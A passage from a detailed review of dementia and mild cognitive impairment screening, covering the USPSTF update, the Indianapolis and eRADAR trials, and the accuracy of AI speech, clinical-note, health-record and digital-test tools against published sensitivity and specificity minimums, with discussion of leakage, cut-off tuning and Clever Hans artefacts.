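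The timing of the update is also unclear. The USPSTF published the research plan in June 2025 and still lists the work as in progress. Gleeson (2026), in *Kennedy appoints 8 new US Preventive Services Task Force members*, reports that the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., named the new members nearly four months after dismissing the panel's two vice chairs. AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026) describes the panel's November 2026 meeting, its first to consider recommendations since March 2025, and does not list cognitive screening among the topics. The outcome matters to companies as well as patients, because most American insurers must cover in full any service the USPSTF grades A or B.

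### The passive digital marker trial

Software that searches medical records could make screening easier to deliver, since it needs no appointment or staff time. In *Digital Detection of Dementia in Primary Care*, Boustani, Ben Miled and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in nine clinics serving mostly low-income areas of Indianapolis. The trial included 5,325 patients aged 65 and over with no recorded diagnosis of MCI or dementia.

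The researchers randomly assigned three clinics to each of three approaches. One group continued usual care. In the second, a machine-learning model called the Passive Digital Marker searched each patient's records and alerted the doctor if the risk of dementia was high. The third group used the same model and also invited patients to complete the Quick Dementia Rating System, a ten-question form, through an online portal. The alerts recommended referral to a memory clinic.

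Neither tool meets both of the initiative's minimums for detection. In earlier studies, the model had 76% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and the questionnaire had 88% sensitivity and 76% specificity. (The trial used a stricter cut-off for the model, so its accuracy there would have been somewhat different.)

| Approach | Patients | New diagnosis of MCI or dementia within a year | Diagnostic tests |
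|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 1,724 | 12.4% | 29.0% |
| Model alone | 1,300 | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Model and questionnaire | 2,301 | 15.4% | 36.7% |

The combined approach led to about 30 more diagnoses per 1,000 patients than usual care. After adjusting for age, sex, race and ethnicity, the researchers estimated that the odds of a diagnosis were 31% higher (95% confidence interval 5% to 64%). The model alone did not increase diagnoses.

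It is odd that the questionnaire made such a difference, because only 21% of the patients in those clinics completed it. The published counts also imply that about 16% of the patients who did not complete it received a diagnosis, compared with about 14% of those who did. For the patients who skipped it, doctors had only the model's alerts, as in the clinics that used the model alone, yet the diagnosis rate in the model-only clinics was 10%.

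Boustani and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire made doctors trust the model more. That would fit the pattern, but so would some other difference between the clinics. They found that differences between clinics explained less than 1% of the variation in diagnoses, though this is hard to measure well with only three clinics in each group. No group used the questionnaire alone, so the researchers cannot tell whether the model contributed anything.

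A more basic limitation is that the researchers counted diagnoses in the medical records but did not check whether they were right or measure whether patients fared better. An alert that makes doctors readier to diagnose dementia could raise the count by adding correct diagnoses, mistaken ones, or both. The protocol, *Digital detection of dementia (D3)*, also describes a planned parallel trial in south Florida. That trial could help settle some of these questions, but its results do not appear to have been published.

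### The eRADAR outreach trials

A second group of researchers used a model called eRADAR to decide whom to invite for a test. It estimates the risk of undiagnosed dementia from medical records, with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.84. *Evaluating Targeted Dementia Screening of High‐Risk Patients in Primary Care* (Barnes, Karliner and colleagues, 2025) reports early results from Kaiser Permanente Washington, a health system, and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF).

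The researchers selected patients aged 65 and over whose scores were in the top 15%. At UCSF they used the top 20% for Black patients, so that the model would detect the same share of cases in that group. They then randomly assigned doctors, along with their high-risk patients, to usual care or outreach. They invited patients in the outreach group to a "brain health" visit, where a research team member gave them the MoCA and asked about mood and daily activities. The patient's own doctor received the findings and decided what to do next.

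Of the invited patients, 29% at Kaiser and 31% at UCSF completed a visit. About half of those who did had results that suggested impairment. At Kaiser, 17% had possible dementia and 32% had possible MCI, and the figures at UCSF were similar. Some of these results may be false positives, because the MoCA flags many healthy people at its usual cut-off.

*Closing the gap in recognizing cognitive impairment* (Lozano, 2026) quotes Sascha Dublin, one of the trial's researchers, as saying that half of the people with a score in the top 15% had dementia or MCI. The trial supports this claim only for people who attended a screening visit. An earlier report, *CHARACTERISTICS ASSOCIATED WITH PRIMARY CARE–BASED DEMENTIA SCREENING VISIT COMPLETION* (Karliner, Dublin and colleagues, 2024), lists 506 visits among 1,709 invited Kaiser patients. If half of those 506 people were impaired, the outreach identified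 possible impairment in about 15% of everyone invited, and nobody knows how many of the other 1,203 were impaired.

The missing patients may well include many of those at highest risk. Completion rates were 52% to 74% lower among older patients than among younger ones, and among Black, Asian and Spanish-speaking patients than among white ones. A programme like this could therefore find more cases overall and still widen the gap between groups.

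The trials were designed to test whether outreach leads to more diagnoses than usual care, but the early results do not include that comparison or any data on how outreach affects patients' health. Kaiser Permanente Washington is already building eRADAR into its records system, according to Lozano.

Testing people who already have a concern looks more promising. HealthDay's *The 5-Cog Paradigm Improves Diagnosis, Management of Dementia* (2024) covers a trial in primary care patients with cognitive concerns that combined a short test with advice to the doctor on what to do next. The odds of follow-up action, such as a new diagnosis, a scan or a referral, were about three times as high as with usual care. Patients who are already worried may be more willing to return, and their doctors may be more willing to act. But this trial also counted what doctors did, which doesn't show whether patients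 benefited.

### Harms of false alarms and missed cases

The USPSTF found limited evidence on the harm from false alarms. Some studies found more stress and depression and a lower quality of life among people who knew they had been diagnosed with cognitive impairment, while others found no such link.

The Indiana trial is reassuring about screening in general. A month after the test, symptoms of depression and anxiety were about the same in both groups. But over 90% of the screened patients tested negative, so their scores could easily hide distress among the few who tested positive, particularly those who were healthy.

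A later Indiana trial followed 1,808 pairs of patients and family members for two years, according to IU School of Medicine's *Study sheds new light on impact of Alzheimer’s screening for caregivers* (2026). Screening did not worsen the relatives' quality of life, depression or anxiety, but it did not prepare them better for caregiving. Only about 5% of the patients screened positive, according to OrthoAtlanta's *Dementia Screening Safe For Families, Trial Finds*, so the average results are also weak evidence about families who received bad news.

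Even a correct positive result can do harm. The USPSTF cites studies in which 10% to 40% of people with MCI returned to normal within about four to five years. Some of them may spend those years expecting dementia that they never develop. Patients who start an older dementia drug such as donepezil risk side effects, including a slow heartbeat and falls.

Missed cases also harm patients. Lozano lists financial scams, accidents, and other illnesses that get worse because the patient forgets to take medicines. Cases are often missed without screening too. The USPSTF cites studies in which primary care doctors had not recognised dementia in 29% to 76% of their patients who had it.

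### Whether early diagnosis helps

Supporters of screening reply that early diagnosis lets patients plan while they can still take part in decisions, and gives doctors a chance to treat them. These benefits are plausible, but the evidence the USPSTF reviewed in 2020 was weak.

In 48 trials, patients taking donepezil, memantine or similar drugs improved by about 1 to 2.5 points more on a 70-point scale than patients on placebo, a difference that doctors would not usually consider important. Four of the trials included people with MCI and found no improvement in their overall cognition. Exercise, cognitive training and similar programmes did not clearly improve cognition either. Two trials measured planning or unmet care needs, and neither found a difference between groups.

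Support for caregivers had somewhat better results. Training and information reduced caregivers' burden by an average of 2.5 points on an 88-point scale, and programmes in which a care manager coordinated services reduced it by about 3.5 to 4 points. But most patients in the training trials had moderate dementia, while screening mainly finds milder cases. None of the treatment trials specifically recruited people whose impairment was found by screening.

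Fowler, who also led the trial with relatives, distinguishes offering a test from connecting families to care. She argues that early diagnosis may help caregivers when it leads to assessment, treatment and continuing support. The evidence on caregivers is consistent with this, but to show that screening causes the benefit, a trial would have to provide those services to everyone who tests positive and persuade most of them to accept.

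Regulators have approved the newer amyloid drugs only for early Alzheimer's disease, so a patient whom a test misses may be too ill to qualify by the time someone notices. If the USPSTF's update finds that the drugs' benefits outweigh their risks, missing a mild case will matter more than in 2020. A pathway that misses a third of impaired people, as the two-step example does, would then be harder to accept.

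## Do published AI models meet the figures?

Some AI models published in 2025 and 2026 reach the Global CEO Initiative's minimums (80% sensitivity and 85% specificity for detection, 85% and 90% for diagnostic support), but mostly on test data from the same source as their training data. Some studies are not a fair test of these figures because they looked for Alzheimer's disease instead of MCI, or used language models that are small or out of date.

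### Speech models

One speech model's sensitivity fell by half when its developers tested it on recordings from a new source. In *Design of an artificial intelligence model to screen spontaneous speech*, Madden, Feldman and colleagues (2026) used 549 recordings from the Pitt collection, in which people with and without Alzheimer's disease describe a drawing of a boy stealing cookies. OpenAI's Whisper model transcribed the recordings. The researchers represented each transcript by its individual words, with rare words counting for more, and by an embedding, a list of numbers that captures the meaning of the whole text. A simple statistical classifier used both to predict whether the speaker had Alzheimer's.

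The test set held 97 recordings from 59 people who did not appear in the training data. The model had a sensitivity of 93% on these recordings, and the published figures imply a specificity of about 91%, so it exceeded both pairs of minimums. It had done much worse on the development set of 115 recordings, which the researchers had also kept apart from training, with a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of about 82%.

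Madden and colleagues then applied the finished model to the Lu collection, which a different project had recorded. The model correctly identified 7 of the 16 people with Alzheimer's, a sensitivity of 44%, and its specificity among 27 unimpaired people was 86%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is wide because there were so few patients, but its upper end, about 70%, is still below 80%. Its lower end is about 20%.

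When the researchers lowered the model's cut-off until sensitivity reached 85%, only 39% of positive results were correct. This is only slightly better than labelling everyone in the group as having Alzheimer's, which would have been correct 37% of the time.

In another test, the researchers added the Lu patients with other diagnoses, mostly other dementias, to imitate the mix of people referred to a memory clinic. Sensitivity was 57% and specificity 76%. The lower specificity is odd because the unimpaired people should have been the same 27 as before, so this result deserves less weight.

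A speech model from July 2026 did much better. *Toward Generalizable Cognitive Impairment Detection with Speech-Based Multimodal Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined two open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2-Audio embedded the sound of each recording, Qwen3-30B embedded the transcript, and a small neural network classified the recording from both embeddings. The recordings came from ADReSS and ADReSSo, two public research challenges that use the same cookie picture. Among 119 test speakers, the model detected 53 of the 59 who were impaired (90%) and, judging by its published precision, cleared 57 of the 60 who were not (95%).

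The sound and the transcript both contributed to the model's accuracy. With the sound alone, sensitivity was 78% and the implied specificity was 87%. With the transcript alone, they were 85% and 87%, which would already be enough for detection.

Huang and colleagues also trained the model on one challenge's data and tested it on the other's. Sensitivity was 89% in one direction and 92% in the other, with implied specificities of 94% and 92%. Using a neural network made a large difference in this test. A support vector classifier, an older and simpler method, had 88% sensitivity on the combined test set but 51% when the researchers trained it on ADReSS and tested it on ADReSSo.

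Huang and colleagues describe the two challenges as having separate groups of speakers, but according to Madden and colleagues, both drew their recordings from the Pitt collection. The test therefore doesn't count as external validation, and some speakers may even appear in both sets. When the researchers repeatedly held out a fifth of the training data, the neural network found an average of only 47% of the impaired speakers. The paper reports 77% accuracy on the same held-out data, which can't be right, because missing that many impaired speakers would limit accuracy to about 73%.

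The impaired speakers whom the model detected scored 20 out of 30 on the MMSE on average, so many of them were well past MCI. The same audio model has done little better than guessing at detecting MCI. *Zero-Shot Cognitive Impairment Detection from Speech Using AudioLLM* (Shahin, Ahmed and Epps, 2025) tested Qwen2-Audio, without training it for the task, on whether it could identify speakers with MCI from 507 spoken picture descriptions in English and Mandarin. With the best prompt, its sensitivity and specificity averaged 57.5%. Guessing would average 50%, and a tool that just met the detection minimum would average 82.5%.

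Shahin and colleagues raised the average to 59% on the official test set by taking a majority vote across five prompts. The best model the challenge's organisers had trained on the same kind of recordings also scored 59%. Training alone therefore can't explain the gap between this study and the one by Huang and colleagues, since trained models did badly on these recordings too.

### Clinical notes

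One system that searches clinical notes for signs of cognitive decline raises very few false alarms but misses many cases. Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, reports in *Autonomous AI Agents Developed to Detect Early Signs of Cognitive Decline* that it tested the system on more than 3,300 notes from 200 of its patients. Sensitivity was 91% on a balanced set of cases. It fell to 62%, with a specificity of 98%, on data chosen to be more realistic, in which 33% of cases were positive.

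CLAI, the research group that built the system, reports in *Building a Digital Clinical Team* (2026) that it runs on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The system has five agents, each with its own instructions. One reads the notes and decides whether they show a cognitive concern. Two others examine its missed cases and false alarms, and two more use their suggestions to improve the first agent's instructions. The cycle repeats until accuracy reaches a target or stops improving.

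This automatic process seems to write instructions about as well as experts do. *An Agentic AI Workflow for Detecting Cognitive Concerns in Real-world Data* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version, based on Llama 3 8B, that scored 0.90 on F1, a measure that combines sensitivity with positive predictive value. Instructions refined by experts scored 0.91. In the later version, the automatic process scored 0.93 and the experts' instructions 0.87, but this comparison used the same data that the agents had used to refine their instructions.

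The reference standard, human reviewers' reading of the notes, contained mistakes. An independent expert re-examined the disagreements and judged the system's answer reasonable in 44% of the cases first counted as misses. If all of those patients were negative, sensitivity would rise from 62% to about 74%, still short of 80%. The system could also be finding fewer than 62% of impaired patients, because a patient whose memory problem was never recorded in the notes would not count as a miss.

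Even so, the notes system might be as useful as a test that meets the minimum. Suppose its figures held among 1,000 older people, 200 of them impaired. It would find 124 cases and raise 16 false alarms, while a test exactly at the detection minimum would find 160 and raise 120. For a doctor who would refer a patient at a 25% chance of impairment, the two have almost the same net benefit (119 and 120 cases). For a doctor who would refer only at a 50% chance, the net benefit is 108 cases for the notes system and 40 for the other test.

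### Health records, and what an AUC implies

Ye and Peng's health-record model can meet the minimum sensitivity or the minimum specificity for detection, but not both. At 80% sensitivity, its specificity is 10 points below the minimum, and its AUC of 0.85 suggests that no other cut-off would meet both. The model relies most on family size, age, education, sex, income and a score for depressive symptoms.

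Many papers report only an AUC, but sensitivity and specificity can be roughly estimated from it if the scores of the impaired and unimpaired groups both follow bell curves with the same spread. For 80% sensitivity, the cut-off must be 0.84 standard deviations from the impaired group's average, towards the unimpaired group's. For 85% specificity, it must be 1.04 standard deviations from the unimpaired group's average, towards the impaired group's. To meet both figures, the two averages must therefore be 1.88 standard deviations apart.

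The AUC depends on the difference between two scores, one from a random person in each group. That difference has a spread √2 times as large as that of a single score, so:

AUC = Φ(distance between the averages ÷ √2)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. A distance of 1.88 gives an AUC of 0.91, the minimum a tool needs for detection. For 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the distance is 2.32 and the AUC is 0.95.

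The same calculation shows what sensitivity to expect at each minimum specificity.

| AUC | Sensitivity at 85% specificity | Sensitivity at 90% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 47% | 37% |
| 0.80 | 56% | 46% |
| 0.85 | 67% | 57% |
| 0.90 | 78% | 70% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 85% |

For Ye and Peng's model, the method predicts a specificity of 73% at 80% sensitivity, close to the 75% they observed. The method is less accurate when one group varies more than the other, which may happen if impairment ranges from very mild to severe. Results from a small test set can also differ from the prediction by chance.

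By this measure most health-record models fall short. The eRADAR model's AUC of 0.79 to 0.84 implies that it would find only about 54% to 64% of cases at 85% specificity. Ye and Peng cite three other models for MCI or cognitive impairment, with AUCs of about 0.75, 0.83 and 0.84. Two more models they cite used other kinds of data and did better. One used activity, sleep and heart rate from wearable trackers and had an AUC of 0.94 or more, and the other added brain scans to clinical data and had an AUC of 0.944. Both would probably be accurate enough for detection if they did as well elsewhere, though a model that needs a brain scan is poorly suited to screening.

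### Digital cognitive tests

Linus Health's Digital Assessment of Cognition comes closest to meeting every figure. In the 75 people whom Schulman and colleagues held back for testing, it fell short only on sensitivity for MCI, which was 82.9%, 2 points below the figure for diagnostic support.

Its AUC for MCI was 0.977, well above 0.95, so the shortfall in sensitivity may come only from the choice of cut-off. A slightly more sensitive cut-off would probably meet both figures for diagnostic support, with a few false alarms. But the lower end of the AUC's confidence interval is 0.891, which would be too low even for detection. The model was better at finding impairment than at grading it. It put 79% of people in the correct group (unimpaired, MCI or dementia) and classed 5 of the 19 people with dementia as having MCI.

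BioCog, a Swedish tablet test, fell 3 percentage points short of the minimum specificity for detection. However, its evaluation was harder than those of most competing tools because it used patients from a new source.

Other tools have passed in smaller or older studies. The 2025 review *Digital Screening for Early Identification of Cognitive Impairment* singles out three:

- A computerised Chinese version of the MoCA had 96% sensitivity and 87% specificity.
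- The Digital Cognitive Screening tool, which tests people through an automated conversation, had 90% and 92%.
- A virtual supermarket, in which people carry out a shopping task, had 94% and 89%.

All three meet the minimum for detection, and the conversational tool also meets the minimum for diagnostic support. The Singapore study of that tool included 43 people with MCI and 50 without, so the tool's true sensitivity could still be slightly below 80%.

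Results for the Cogstate Brief Battery, a set of computerised tests of reaction speed, attention, learning and working memory, differ widely between samples. *Clinical utility of the cogstate brief battery in identifying cognitive impairment* (2013) compared 107 people who had MCI with memory loss and 653 healthy adults. *A systematic review of the diagnostic accuracy of automated tests* reports that, in this comparison, the battery's learning and memory score had 80.4% sensitivity and 84.7% specificity, with an AUC of 0.91. The sensitivity and specificity are almost exactly the initiative's detection minimum, and the AUC matches the one predicted by the calculation above. In a population sample, however, the battery's sensitivity for MCI was only 38%.

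In Cogstate's newest study, *Remote, unsupervised assessment of cognitive impairment and decline in Alzheimer’s disease* (Maruff, Albala and colleagues, 2026), people without dementia took the company's battery in a clinic and then at home every six months. Scores were similar in the two settings. People with MCI and amyloid in the brain did worse at the start and declined faster than unimpaired people without amyloid. These results support testing at home, but differences between group averages don't show how many individuals the battery would classify correctly.

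### The results side by side

The table's last column shows the highest pair of minimums each result reaches, whatever condition the study looked for. An asterisk marks a specificity calculated from other published figures.

| Tool | People tested | Reference standard | Sensitivity | Specificity | Were the data new to the model? | Minimums reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Speech** | | | | | | |
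| Word and embedding model (Madden and colleagues) | 59, Alzheimer's or unimpaired | Diagnosis in the Pitt collection | 93% | 91%* | New people, same source | 85/90 |
| Same model | 43, Alzheimer's or unimpaired | Diagnosis in the Lu collection | 44% | 86% | New source | Neither |
| Qwen2-Audio and Qwen3-30B (Huang and colleagues) | 119, Alzheimer's or unimpaired | Diagnosis in the challenge data | 90% | 95%* | Held out, same source | 85/90 |
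| Same method, trained on one challenge and tested on the other | 71 and 48 | Diagnosis in the challenge data | 89% and 92% | 94%* and 92%* | Other challenge, same parent collection | 85/90 |
| Qwen2-Audio without training (Shahin and colleagues) | 507 recordings, MCI or unimpaired | Diagnosis in the challenge data | 57.5% (average of the two) | | No training on the task | Neither |
| **Clinical notes** | | | | | | |
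| Llama 3.1 8B agents (Mass General Brigham) | 200 patients in the whole study | Human reading of the notes | 62% | 98% | Separate validation data, same hospital group | Neither |
| **Health records** | | | | | | |
| Gradient boosting, low cut-off (Ye and Peng) | 640, MCI or unimpaired | MoCA and further tests, Chinese criteria | 80% | 75% | Held out, same clinics | Neither |
| **Digital tests** | | | | | | |
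| Digital Assessment of Cognition, MCI (Schulman and colleagues) | 56, MCI or unimpaired | Specialist diagnosis | 83% | 100% | Held out, same source | 80/85 |
| Same test, any impairment | 75 | Specialist diagnosis | 91% | 100% | Held out, same source | 85/90 |
| BioCog | 403 with cognitive symptoms | 30-minute set of tests | 88% | 82% | New source | Neither |

Every result that reaches a pair of minimums was measured on data from the same source as the model's training data, or from the same parent collection. The two results from a clearly new source reach neither pair, though BioCog comes close. Two results are too few to generalize from, but no tool in the table has met the initiative's figures in external validation.

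In the table, only the Digital Assessment of Cognition reached a minimum for MCI alone, and its test group was very small.

### Averages across many studies

Three meta-analyses from autumn 2025 cover ordinary digital tests as well as AI models. All three concern MCI or the nearly identical diagnosis of mild neurocognitive disorder.

| Meta-analysis | Tools | Studies pooled | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
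|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | Speech analysis | 22 for sensitivity, 15 for specificity | 80% (71% to 90%) | 77% (65% to 89%) |
| Bonvino and colleagues | Digital tools | 32 | 81% (78% to 84%) | 80% (76% to 83%) |
| Um Din and colleagues | Touchscreen tests | 34 | 81% (78% to 84%) | 83% (79% to 86%) |

The average tool reaches the sensitivity needed for detection but falls 2 to 8 percentage points short on specificity. Its sensitivity and specificity are both well below the figures for diagnostic support.

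*Digital Tools for Mild Cognitive Impairment* (Bonvino, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) pooled results from 4,786 people and found that they varied widely between studies, mainly because some tools were more accurate than others. Differences in cut-off explained very little of the variation. Moving the cut-off would therefore not be enough for the average tool to meet the figures. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, raising its specificity to 85% would lower its sensitivity to about 74%.

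Touchscreen tests are closer to the minimum. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Touchscreen-Based Tests for Mild Cognitive Disorders* (Um Din, Maronnat and colleagues, 2025) pooled results from 4,500 people after leaving out 13 poor-quality studies. At 85% specificity, the average touchscreen test would have a sensitivity of about 79%, only one point below the minimum. Tests on mobile devices averaged 82% sensitivity and 85% specificity, which meets the detection minimum, but those on fixed devices had a specificity of only 75%. Tests shorter than ten minutes did about as well as longer ones, and self-administered tests did as well as those given by an examiner. Sensitivity ranged from 41% to 100% across individual studies, and specificity from 56% to 100%, so the average is a poor guide to the accuracy of any one product.

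The speech figures are the least reliable of the three. In *Diagnostic utility of speech-based biomarkers in mild cognitive impairment*, Jafari, Andrew and Rockwood (2025) report no variation between studies beyond chance, yet the sensitivities in their table range from 44% to 96%. They probably calculated each study's margin of error from its sample size alone, which would make the margins far too wide and hide the variation. Their pooled AUC of 0.78 is also low for a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 77%, which would normally go with an AUC of about 0.87. This may be partly because the measures came from different studies.

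Some of the studies that Jafari and colleagues list reach the detection minimum. A Japanese study used counting, word-finding and picture-description tasks with 46 people with MCI and 43 without, and reported 88% sensitivity and 87% specificity. A Spanish study used a reading task and a spoken sentence with 24 people in each group, and reported 83% sensitivity and 93% specificity. Both studies tested their models by leaving out one participant at a time, so neither tested its model on people from a new source.

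Models did worse in larger studies in the same table. In a German study that tested speech remotely in 404 people, 48 of them with MCI, the model had 79% sensitivity and 72% specificity. In an American study of 797 people, a model that used recordings of their neuropsychological tests had an AUC of 0.74, which implies that it would find fewer than half of the people with MCI at 85% specificity.

### How quickly the language models have changed

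Early chatbots were too inaccurate to be useful for this task, and their scores are now out of date. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care*, a 2026 review, describes a test of ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard on transcripts of the 71 ADReSSo test recordings. Without special training, they distinguished Alzheimer's from normal cognition with 52%, 38% and 54% accuracy, respectively. GPT-4 answered "unsure" for more than half of the people with Alzheimer's. Bard identified 89% of the people with Alzheimer's but at most 28% of the healthy speakers.

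Later methods did far better on the same challenge. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier system that used GPT-3.5 to represent the transcripts and a trained classifier to classify them. It had 97% sensitivity and about 64% specificity, inferred from its precision. Their own model, trained only on the other challenge's data, had 89% sensitivity and 94% specificity. Some of the gain comes from training a classifier instead of asking a chatbot to classify the transcripts, so the scores don't isolate the effect of newer language models.

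In one experiment, Huang and colleagues replaced Qwen3-30B with the smaller, older Qwen2.5-7B and kept everything else the same. The neural network's sensitivity fell from 90% to 86% and its implied specificity from 95% to 88%, which put it below the figures for diagnostic support. The accuracy of the three other classifiers they tried changed by less than one point, so the better language model helped only when paired with the neural network.

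Some chatbots screen patients through conversation. *DiAbot*, a 2026 paper on one such system, cites an earlier chatbot built on a language model that had 85% sensitivity and 88% specificity for early dementia. Those figures would meet the detection minimum, but early dementia is easier to detect than MCI.

*Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer’s disease*, a review that searched the literature up to April 2026, found only three studies of diagnosis with generative models. Their models were right 94% to 97% of the time on data from their own source and less often on outside data. One model's accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points when it had to choose between three diagnostic groups, a much smaller drop than that of the speech model of Madden and colleagues.

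The notes system, the two Qwen studies and the early chatbot tests all used models much weaker than the best available in late 2026. Madden and colleagues also tried BioMixtral, a language model for medical text, but dropped it after it reached only 71% accuracy on the training data, even with worked examples in the prompt. That result reflects one older model and one way of prompting it. A current model could score higher on the same recordings, but researchers would still have to test it on people with MCI from a new source to show that it meets the minimums.

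## Does study design explain the shortfall?

Many early studies were designed in ways that overstated their models' accuracy, and scores often fell when the same models were tested on new patients. This explains much of the gap between early and later results. But it can't by itself explain why models miss the Global CEO Initiative's figures, because correcting these designs lowers the scores and makes the shortfall larger. A model that is accurate enough could fail only by chance or because of faults that lower its score, such as a badly placed cut-off or wrong labels.

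### Clear cases and very healthy volunteers

Like the specialist studies of paper tests, many AI studies compare clear cases with healthy volunteers and leave out everyone in between. Madden and colleagues report that in the Pitt speech recordings, people with Alzheimer's averaged 17.8 out of 30 on the MMSE and unimpaired speakers averaged 29.0. A doctor would rarely need software to tell the two groups apart.

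Who a study enrolls can change a test's measured accuracy, even when the test and cut-off stay the same. Suppose scores follow bell curves with the same spread, and that people with MCI average 1.5 standard deviations below unimpaired people, while people with clear dementia average 3 below. With the cut-off set for 85% specificity, the test detects 98% of dementia cases and 68% of MCI cases. Excluding the lowest-scoring tenth of unimpaired people raises the measured specificity from 85% to 94%.

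*Effects of disease severity distribution on the performance of quantitative diagnostic methods* makes the same point with simulated cholesterol measurements. Accuracy can be close to 100% in a sample of very ill and very healthy people, but is much lower in a sample of people near the boundary between the two, even if half of each sample has the disease.

Two of the tools that miss the accuracy thresholds, BioCog and Ye and Peng's model, were tested on people who were harder to classify, so their results are probably closer to what a clinic would see.

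### Cut-offs chosen on the test data

If researchers try every cut-off on the test patients and report the best one, some of its apparent accuracy is luck. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues measured this effect in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (2024) by drawing thousands of simulated studies from the pooled data of 44,503 people. Picking the best cut-off in each simulated study exaggerated sensitivity, especially in small studies, while specificity stayed within one percentage point of its true value.

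They also cite an earlier experiment of the same kind with a questionnaire for postnatal depression. Studies of 100 people exaggerated sensitivity by an average of 7 percentage points, compared with 1 point in studies of 1,000. In the smaller studies, the cut-off that appeared best ranged from 5 to 17. An exaggeration of 7 points would make a tool with a true sensitivity of 75% appear to meet the 80% minimum.

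A study of MCI shows a different effect, that of choosing the cut-off on the test data. In *Identifying Mild Cognitive Impairment from Routinely Collected Physical, Functional and Psychosocial Measures*, Kodama, Ohnuma and colleagues (2026) used health check-up data from northern Japan, such as walking speed, age and schooling, to predict which of 2,650 older people had MCI. They chose the cut-off this way in the first version of their paper, then later corrected it and published both results for the 795 people in the test set.

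| Where the cut-off came from | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | 82% | 51% | 133 |
| Training data | 60% | 70% | 130 |

Sensitivity fell by 22 points, but specificity rose by about 20, so the sum of the two fell by only about 2 points. A reader who looked only at sensitivity would have thought the tool met the minimum. Neither cut-off comes close to meeting the minimums for both sensitivity and specificity, so tuning the cut-off made this model look better but doesn't explain why it fell short.

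### Patients shared between training and test sets

Data leakage occurs when information from the test set reaches the model during training. This usually happens when researchers have several scans or recordings of each person and split them at random, so the same person ends up in both the training and test sets. The model can then identify the person instead of the disease.

*Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis* (Young, Gates and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 44 studies, many of which used brain scans. Reported accuracy was higher in studies where leakage was more likely.

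| Risk of leakage | Studies | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 27 | 66% to 90%, average 78.5% |
| Moderate | 11 | 85% to 96%, average 91.3% |
| High | 6 | 95% to 99% |

These studies differed in other ways too, so leakage may not account for the whole pattern. The best evidence comes from one study that split the same data both ways. Accuracy was 94% with leakage and 66% without it.

The effect also occurs with EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity. In *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, a network identified Alzheimer's with 99.8% accuracy when segments of the same person's recording could appear in both the training and test sets.

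Researchers have become more careful to avoid leakage. Young and colleagues judged two of the three studies from 2016 to 2019 to be at high risk of it, compared with about 10% of those from 2022 and 2023. But *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease*, a 2026 review, found that studies which cut scans into slices or patches still seldom reported whether they had kept each person's images together when dividing the data for training and testing.

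Models still fall short in the studies that avoided leakage. In a group with equal numbers of impaired and unimpaired people, a tool that just met the detection minimum would be right 82.5% of the time, 4 points above the average in those studies. Leakage also doesn't explain the worst drop among the speech models. Madden and colleagues kept each person's recordings in a single set, and their model's sensitivity still fell from 93% to 44% on recordings from a new source.

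### Models that learn the room or the interviewer

A model can also score well by picking up differences in microphone or clinic that happen to go with the diagnosis. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do sums but was reacting to its questioner.

*Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024) describes a model trained only on the participants' speech in the Pitt recordings. When given only the interviewer's speech, the model still identified which interviews were with people who had Alzheimer's 83.1% of the time. Interviewers may speak differently to people who are struggling, which would be a real, if indirect, sign of impairment. But according to Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, the same project reached nearly 100% accuracy using only the silent parts of the recordings. The silences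 had been joined together without information about their length, so the model probably relied on background noise.

Jouaiti and Ma then tested five speech collections for other conditions, including depression and Parkinson's disease. Models often did as well on silence alone as on the full recording. In a collection of people who stutter, a model used silence to identify where a recording had been made, with an F1 score of 0.89. But in one Parkinson's collection, the same method scored 0.46 on silence and 0.74 on full recordings. Some test sets were also tiny. One collection had 15 speakers, so its test set, a fifth of them, was only three people.

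The words in a recording can also reveal the diagnosis, so removing the noise is not enough. In *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) report that they removed the interviewers' words from the Pitt data because interviewers prompted impaired speakers more often. They also had to standardise the transcription in a second collection, where its style differed between diagnostic groups.

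This casts doubt on some of the best speech results. Huang and colleagues' model uses audio from the Pitt collection, so background noise may have contributed to its 90% sensitivity. Transcripts alone gave 85% sensitivity, however, and noise should affect them much less. Madden and colleagues used only transcripts, but they do not describe removing the interviewer's words. If those words stayed in, the model may have learned how Pitt's interviewers behaved, which would not have helped it on another project's recordings.

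### Cut-offs in a new population

A cut-off chosen in one clinic may be too strict or too lenient in another. *Lessons learned from applying established cut-off values of questionnaires* tested two published pairs of cut-offs for somatic symptom disorder (physical symptoms that cause excessive distress) on the same primary care patients. Both pairs came from settings where the disorder was common. One pair flagged 9% of the patients and the other 23%.

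A misplaced cut-off alone would lower either sensitivity or specificity and raise the other. In Madden and colleagues' study, both fell on the new recordings. When the researchers lowered the cut-off until sensitivity reached 85%, the results imply that specificity dropped to about 20%. The model had largely lost its ability to rank impaired speakers above unimpaired ones, so no cut-off could have made both measures acceptable. The new speakers were also older, with an average age of 79 compared with 68, and nobody had recorded their MMSE scores, so their impairment may have been milder.

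BioCog is more encouraging, since its memory-clinic cut-off narrowly missed only the minimum specificity in primary care. A slightly stricter cut-off might have met both minimums for detection, but the researchers would have had to confirm that on new patients.

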